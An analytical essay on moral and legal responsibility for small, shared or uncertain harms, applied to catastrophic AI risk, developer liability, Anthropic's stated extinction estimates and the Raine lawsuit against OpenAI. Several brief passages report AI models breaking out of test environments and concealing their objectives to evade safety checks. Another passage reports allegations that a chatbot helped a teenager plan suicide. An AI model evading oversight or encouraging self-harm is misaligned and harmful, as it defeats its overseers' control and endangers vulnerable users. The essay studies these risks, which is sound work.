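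Parfit uses the example to attack several mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. One is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners. On this view, a fifth who joins them gets credit for twenty lives, although the other four would have saved everyone without him and he could have saved ten more people elsewhere. Another mistake is to consider only the effects of one act at a time. If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference by itself, but it would be absurd to say that neither man did wrong.

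Parfit also objects to ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are high or people take the chance very often. If a hundred nuclear reactors each had a thousand components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any day, an engineer who ignored such chances could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. Parfit makes the same objection to ignoring tiny effects on very large numbers of people, including effects that nobody notices.

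Parfit originally gave two explanations of what the torturers do wrong. Each torturer adds a little pain to a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. Each also belongs to a group that together does terrible harm, and Parfit thought this could make an act wrong even if the act by itself harmed no one. Petersson points out in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the appeal to groups rested mainly on intuitions about cases like the two gunmen, in which more people act than the harm requires.

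Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button for fun. The machines have already been half primed, either by other torturers or by lightning. The victims feel the same pain in both cases, so Parfit could not see why it should matter whether other people had contributed. He concluded that we should look at what each person's act does, or what that person has reason to think it will do. On this view, the gunmen are to blame because each intended to kill and had reason to believe that he would, although neither made his victim worse off.

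An act that harms many people slightly can do as much harm in total as one that harms a single person seriously. Suppose a thousand drivers with broken exhaust filters shorten the lives of a thousand neighbours, and each driver takes one hour from each neighbour. Nobody would notice the loss of one hour. But if each driver had instead taken a thousand hours, or about six weeks, from a different neighbour, the neighbours would have lost exactly as much. Parfit thinks the two kinds of driving are equally wrong. He suggests picturing the concentrated version because people feel too little sympathy when an act does very little to each of very many people.

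Some philosophers reply that pain nobody can feel is not pain, so there is nothing to add up. But if no press of the button made a victim's pain worse, it is hard to see how a thousand presses could. Parfit concludes that people can be wrong about whether their own pain has changed. Shrader-Frechette doubts this and also thinks torture is a misleading model for most real harms. A factory's emissions may damage cells and raise the chance of cancer without causing pain. She prefers to ask how much risk each act adds, which scientists can often measure. She cites an estimate that one rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose) causes about 0.0002 cancers per person exposed, so an operator who gives ten thousand people one rad each should expect two more cancers.

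Shrader-Frechette counts the added risk as a harm in itself. Bowen and Rowe would reject this view, but her method does not depend on it. Someone who counts only the cancers as harms can still use the method to predict how many there will be, and the operator does not need to know what any other company has released.

A more serious objection is that some contributions have no effect on anyone's risk. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes choices that would prevent serious harm if enough people made them, although no one person's choice seems to matter. One example is a shopper who is considering giving up chicken because of how farms treat the birds. One reply is that if the shop orders another thousand chickens after every thousand sales, each chicken she buys has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering an order for a thousand,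 so on average it adds one chicken to the shop's orders.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this reply fails. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), part of his case is that suppliers keep spare stock, so a shopper who knew the details might be confident that her purchase was far from the point that triggers an order. Her real chance of making a difference could then be much lower than the average suggests. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky writes that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference.

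They may be right about shoppers, but an AI developer is rarely in a shopper's position. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and each has millions of users. If those models together make attacks on hospitals more common, one company's decision to add safeguards would probably affect how many attacks succeed.

### "Someone else would build it"

A large developer can still say that its decision made no difference, because a rival would have built the same system. As a claim about injury, the argument runs:

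1. If we did not build this system, another company would.
2. The same people would then suffer the same harm.
3. An act injures people only if they would have been better off without it.
4. So we injure no one by building it.

Parfit's own view of harm supports the third step. He imagines that you can save either J's life or K's arm, and that someone else will certainly save J if you don't. He says you should save K's arm, because J will live either way. If we should ignore a benefit somebody else would have provided, it seems we should also ignore a harm somebody else would have done. A company that used this argument would also have to give up credit for any cures its rivals would have found.

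A company can reduce expected harm by holding back a dangerous system even if a rival would probably build one instead. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, or 20,000 expected deaths. If the company is 90% sure that a rival would build an equally dangerous system in its place, holding back would still prevent 2,000 expected deaths.

The rival must also replace the company, not just work alongside it. If five companies each build a system with an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one company drops out and the other four carry on as before, it falls to about 7.8%. The fifth company therefore adds risk even though the other four would have built their systems anyway.

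Delay also changes the harm. If the company holds back and a rival needs another year, most of the people who would die get another year of life, and researchers get a year to find the fault. The company may also be the reason its rival is building at all, perhaps by having shown that a method works or drawn investors into the field. Parfit makes a related point about the gunmen. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each helped cause the other's shot by agreeing, before the victim's death was certain.

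The premises will sometimes be true, and several companies may then be able to make the argument about the same disaster. If a million people died, each company could correctly say that they would have died even if it had held back. It would not follow that the industry had injured nobody, because the victims would have lived if all the companies had held back. Parfit thinks that if there is any chance that enough others will hold back, each should do so, provided it loses nothing by it. He admits that the case changes when a company would lose something by holding back alone. A company that accepts that its system will injure people but says competition leaves it no choice is denying responsibility. It needs different evidence from a company that says nobody will be worse off.

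### When courts relax the rule

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California Supreme Court case, concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Years later, some of their daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took. Shrader-Frechette notes that in a similar Michigan case, a causal chain led from a particular manufacturer to each victim, but nobody could establish it.

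The California court let Judith Sindell sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills. A company with a tenth of the market would pay a tenth of the damages in every case. It would pay many women it had never harmed, but across all the cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

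This works because the pills were much the same whoever made them. AI models differ a great deal, and a model with 5% of users and no safeguards could give attackers more help than a model with 50% of users and safeguards in place. A court would have to divide the damages according to how dangerous each model was, which is harder to measure than sales.

The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one employer and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos usually causes. Scientists could not tell which employer's dust had caused the cancer, so no worker could prove that any one employer had probably caused his illness. The Lords held that an employer was liable if it had carelessly and materially increased the risk. But the workers had to be ill before they could claim,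 so this rule would not have helped Michael Buckley, the healthy pipe fitter.

These decisions also do little for the 140 patients. Sindell and the asbestos workers had good evidence of what had made them ill and lacked only the name of the company, but the 140 cannot show that the chemical made them ill. A court could award each of them 29% of full damages, much as some courts do for a lost chance of recovery. If full damages were $1 million each, the company would pay $40 million, which equals the harm it did. But the 40 people it injured would get less than a third of their losses, and most of the money would go to people it did not injure.

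Legislatures can be more generous than courts to people who cannot prove what caused their injuries. Between 1951 and 1962, American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout, and officers marched some of them to within 300 yards of where a bomb had just gone off. Thousands of servicemen or their survivors later sought compensation. Shrader-Frechette reports that courts awarded benefits to only ten men, because the others could not prove that they had received enough radiation to cause their injuries. In 1988 Congress required the government to presume that certain cancers in these veterans came from their service. To compensate the men whose service made them ill, the law also pays some who would have become ill anyway.

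People harmed by AI may not know which country's courts to sue in. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. A patient who follows its bad advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the law has not settled what the American developer owes her. If she lived in the European Union, its revised Product Liability Directive could help her. In technically complex cases, the directive lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company shows otherwise.

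### Making developers pay beforehand

All these rules assume that somebody survives to sue and that the company can pay. Extinction would leave nobody to sue or to pay, and a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion if the catastrophe happens, so its expected liability is only $5 billion. A $20 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $250 billion but the company's expected liability by only $2.5 billion, so the company would have little financial reason to take it. In the case of extinction, the expected liability is zero. Executives would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction because they would die too, but the law would not add to that reason.

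In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes an accident small enough for its developer to pay for, courts add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe the developer had risked. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of $100 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the same fault has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $50 billion for that accident would make the developer's expected cost at release $10 billion as well.

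This would deter a developer only if dangerous systems tend to cause smaller accidents that people notice and trace. If a system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, there would be no earlier accident to sue over. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely. American law would have to change too, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and in the example, a minor accident that did $10 million of damage would lead to an award 5,000 times as large.

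In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) uses nuclear power as a model for special rules covering events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic but insurable losses. Developers would be liable without any proof of carelessness. They alone would be liable, so victims would not have to divide the blame between a developer and the businesses that use its model. This would help the patient with the chatbot if the harm were large enough, but not a victim who could not tell which of four developers' models the attackers had used.

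The law would limit how much a developer could owe but require it to buy insurance up to that limit. Trout points out that a company's liability already stops at what it can pay, so a limit well above that, backed by insurance, would make more money available to victims. Insurance also turns an uncertain future loss into a bill the company has to pay now. Trout thinks this matters because the leading developers may be those who most underestimate the danger. Insurers, who would have to pay after a disaster, would have reason to inspect developers and charge more for dangerous practices.

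Nuclear power offers some precedent for this. American nuclear operators must carry liability insurance, and the single pool of insurers that provides it sends engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also belong to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. The institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking warnings he had ignored to the company's board and the government regulator. But nuclear inspectors can check pipes and valves against a well-understood design, and nobody yet has an equally reliable way to inspect an AI model for the faults that might cause a catastrophe. Trout does not suggest that insurance could replace regulation.

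Trout also doubts that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less. That would be a reason to raise the limit for anyone who thinks developers are taking too much risk.

Private insurers cannot cover extinction, so Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), responds to Weil by proposing that the government charge developers fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Unlike punitive damages, these fees could be charged before an accident. If each life is valued at $10 million, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, which a very large company might be able to pay. The fee for a 1% chance would be $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output, and would amount to a ban because no developer could pay it.

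## Developers who state the danger and continue

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI do what people intend, publicly estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and Anthropic continued to build stronger models. Trout's fee would in effect prohibit even a 1% risk.

His estimate is a problem for the view that developers continue because they have persuaded themselves that nobody will get hurt. Some of the people closest to the technology say it may hurt everybody. These people either have an excuse that doesn't depend on denying the injury, or make no excuse and think the risk is justified.

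### What Anthropic's staff said

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, whose parting warning Gary Marcus and the Pentagon's Emil Michael rejected. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after about three years of research into training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

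If Coxon is right, OpenAI's staff resemble the offender who is only dimly aware that he has a victim. Anthropic's staff know whom they might kill, so they must have different reasons for continuing.

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at the company, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior people are, the more it worries them. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

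These statements are good evidence of what some developers believe, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and a company whose founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely probably attracts people who were already worried. Marks's remark about senior staff is an impression rather than a survey result. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus welcomes Coxon's posts for revealing how people at the two companies think, but he rejects the forecast and says parts of it lie outside Coxon's expertise.

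Some critics attacked Coxon himself. Marcus mentions false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. This fits what Sykes and Matza called "condemnation of the condemners".

Others suspected that the warning was a marketing stunt, since a product that could end the world sounds impressive. Coxon denied this. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing both companies of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their value. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried that it would have to cut corners later, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and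 China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

Anthropic did not dispute the danger. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and pointed to its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

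### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, seven weeks after the resignation, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Companies must disclose risks to investors in a prospectus. From a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk appears only briefly and only in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot".

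The wording on extinction supports his point. As quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI systems without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hubinger had written "we believe", whereas the prospectus attributes the concerns to people, some of them inside the company, and leaves open whether the company shares them.

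But Anthropic is more direct about other dangers. It says AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale". It also says that "our most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Here the company makes the claim itself, about its own products. So Mowshowitz's description is right about extinction but would be wrong about catastrophes in general, since a biological weapon could kill millions of people.

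He is also right that the prospectus treats the subject briefly. The sentence about existential risk has 61 words. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) reports that the prospectus has about 69,800 words on risk. Mowshowitz's commentary has three headings about AI killing everyone, so the subject probably comes up more than once in the prospectus, but it is still a very small part of it.

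In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, does a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and the company warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

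We should be careful about inferring beliefs from these statements. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a reason to mention even remote ones. They also have a reason to avoid phrases that a plaintiff could quote, and Anthropic acknowledges this when it warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate is better evidence of what Amodei thinks than anything lawyers drafted.

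Chakravorti makes a different complaint, that the prospectus treats each harm as a loss to Anthropic. It mentions a catastrophe because it could damage the company's reputation, business and finances. It leaves out the people who would die, though nobody had to decide to omit them, because a prospectus exists to protect investors. Sykes and Matza did not consider this way of losing sight of victims, in which the form of a document directs attention away from them even when its writer has no wish to look away.

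Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) states on the cover that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. One could reasonably ask how Anthropic strikes that balance when its conduct could kill some of those people.

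### Three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied how governments and bystanders respond to atrocities, distinguished three forms of denial in *States of Denial* (2001). In literal denial, people say the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but interpret them as less harmful. In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their meaning but deny that they need to act on them.

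The factory manager could use any of the three. He could say that no solvent reached the wells, or that some did but that a trace impurity is not poisoning. Or he could agree that he is poisoning people, express regret and leave the drain open.

Anthropic does not engage in literal denial. In September, Amodei accused the industry of having lied about AI risks for too long, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The prospectus shows some sign of interpretive denial, if Mowshowitz is right that it mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. But the same people have used much stronger words elsewhere, so this looks more like caution in front of investors than a settled view.

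That leaves implicatory denial, which fits the outward facts. The company admits that its technology might kill everyone and continues to build it. But calling this denial assumes that the danger requires the company to stop. Someone who thinks it requires something else, and says why, may be mistaken without being in denial. If we called every such person a denier, the term would mean only that we disagreed with them. We have to look at the developers' reasons before we can decide whether they are in denial.

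### The case for continuing

Amodei sets out his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks refusing to build AI would deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety.

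As an answer to Coxon, the argument runs:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The danger is smaller if a careful company is among the leaders.
3. A company can stay among the leaders only by building such systems itself.
4. So Anthropic makes people safer by building them than it would by stopping.

This goes further than the claim that someone else would build it, because Anthropic claims to make things better.

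If that is true, Hubinger's 10% is no objection to working there. If the chance of extinction is 10% with Anthropic in the race and would be 12% without it, the company is preventing 160 million expected deaths. But if Anthropic makes the others hurry, and the chance would have been only 9% without it, the company is causing 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate is consistent with both scenarios, so the whole case depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody knows how to measure.

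Some evidence supports the second step. In 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year, and California now requires large developers to have one. Researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying alignment with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

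OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about what Google would do with powerful AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as the more responsible one. Each time, people who distrusted the leading developer added another competitor. Every developer can cite less careful rivals as a reason to continue, but they cannot all be the most careful.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about. It had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. This weakens the first step of the argument, that the others will go on at the same speed without Anthropic. A company at the back of the field could plausibly make that claim, but Anthropic, as the leader, helps to set the speed.

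AI's benefits are a separate argument for continuing, and delay does have victims. Suppose AI would prevent five million deaths a year once it was ready. If it arrived a year later, five million people would die whom it could have saved. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a reduction of more than about 0.75 points would be enough.

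Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. On his figures of 10% to 25%, cutting the risk by just a tenth would lower it by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, so a year's delay would be worth it even if AI were going to abolish death. If the risk were 0.1%, the same proportional cut would lower it by only 0.01 points, which is less than the 0.06 needed to justify the delay.

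Amodei concludes that companies must slow down. He and Coxon disagree about how much, and about who should go first. According to paddo, Coxon said the situation might call for a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He commits Anthropic to taking one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two steps, common limits on the speed of progress and agreements with authoritarian governments, depend on other companies and countries.

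### Justification or excuse

Anthropic's position is largely an open justification. Amodei states the danger, gives reasons for continuing and makes claims that others can dispute, as Coxon did by leaving.

Marks's first reason, commercial pressure, explains why companies keep building, but it does not justify a risk of killing people, any more than a haulage firm's tight margins justify sending out lorries with bad brakes. As an excuse, it is a denial of responsibility. The two reasons are easy to confuse because a company that wants to stay ahead for safety will usually behave much like one that wants to stay ahead for money.

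Developers who act on the danger they state should behave differently from those in implicatory denial when safety requires a large sacrifice. Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations to add safeguards after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and got into real computer systems. Anthropic said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. In October it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had employee-like access, and that it could not veto their reports. Someone in complete implicatory denial would have made none of these changes, but they required far less sacrifice than giving up the lead. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, in the same summer as the break-outs.

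The evidence hardest to reconcile with Amodei's essay concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. In September he wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later Anthropic filed a prospectus that, according to Mowshowitz, makes it the core of the business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. This gives investors the impression that Anthropic has to pursue it, although "if at all" suggests the company might decide not to. Perhaps Anthropic was telling investors what they wanted to hear. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

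If Anthropic's reason for building AI is that it can do so more safely than others, that justification has to be able to fail. The company should be able to describe a result that would make it stop even if its rivals went on, such as a failed safety test that it could not fix. Hubinger's admission that no plan is clearly on track already counts against the claim that the company can build a superintelligence safely, though not against the weaker claim that its rivals would do worse. If no finding could lead the company to stop, then admitting the danger would not affect what it did, and Cohen's third form of denial would be the right description.

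### The charge that warnings hide present victims

Other critics think that developers admit the danger because it suits them. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse by talking about a future in which their products destroy civilisation, which draws attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that those products already cause.

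This would be an example of making conduct look better by comparing it with something worse, which White, Bandura and Bero described in the tobacco and lead industries. A hiring program that unfairly rejects women can seem minor compared with the end of the world. The women it rejects would then be overlooked in favor of future victims, which is again denial of the victim.

Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on training advanced models, and Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who signed kept to it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was warning of extinction and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.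 He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the extinction story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan.

Timing is weak evidence of cause. The AI Act became law in 2024 with its rules on hiring, credit and policing, despite the talk of extinction. The Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and its stated purpose was to reduce the burden on business. She borrowed her words about extinction from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but so did many academics with no company to protect.

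Scott Alexander answers the charge that fear of AI is a corporate plot by pointing out that many of the worried researchers have no ties to the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction was a not unreasonable estimate. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it does less to show that they don't benefit from it. An executive can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and still prefer that senators ask him about extinction rather than about the workers who label his company's data.

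### The Raine case

According to his parents, Adam Raine was one of the people already hurt. The sixteen-year-old Californian killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with Adam, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in.

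In its November 2025 reply to the court, OpenAI could not call the Raines' injury speculative, and it disputed the cause instead. It said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. With the first claim, OpenAI pointed to another cause, as the lead and tobacco companies did. With the last, it shifted responsibility to Adam. Any of the claims could be true, and a court would have to test them against the record of what he and the chatbot wrote.

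A month before that reply, OpenAI had published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that implies about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT may have helped many of them, and the estimate does not show that it harmed any. But if its answers made matters worse for even one in ten thousand, that would be 120 people a week. OpenAI would not have to answer in court for any of those cases unless a family came forward with a name and a transcript.

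Having an identified victim changed a good deal in this case, though perhaps not through sympathy, since the experiments on identified victims have held up poorly. The Raines have the right to sue and a record of the conversations, so they can force the company to give an account of one particular death. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after they sued, though it may have been planning them already.

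The distraction charge draws some of its appeal from the contrast between how companies treat catastrophic risk and how they treat present harm. Altman signed the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while OpenAI contested its responsibility for Adam Raine's death. These positions are consistent, since he could believe that future systems may kill everyone and that ChatGPT did not kill Raine. But agreeing that AI is dangerous in general exposes a company to little liability, because nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that has not happened, whereas an admission in the Raine case could be expensive. A company's candor about the general danger is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat people who say it has already hurt them.

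### Whether the warnings distract anyone

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

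Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but did not significantly reduce their concern about present harms. The experiments averaged about 3,600 people each, so a large drop would have been hard to miss. This suggests that people can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about present harms.

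The experiments are less informative about the people Kayser-Bril has in mind. A survey participant can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A few headlines are also far less exposure than three years of speeches by famous executives.

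Researchers could test the charge against institutions by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases on discrimination or unsafe chatbots before and after 2023, and by comparing countries where politicians talked a lot about extinction with countries where they did not. They would also need to allow for the growth of AI, which probably increased attention to every kind of harm.

In California, at least, concern about catastrophic AI risk did not prevent action on other harms. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.
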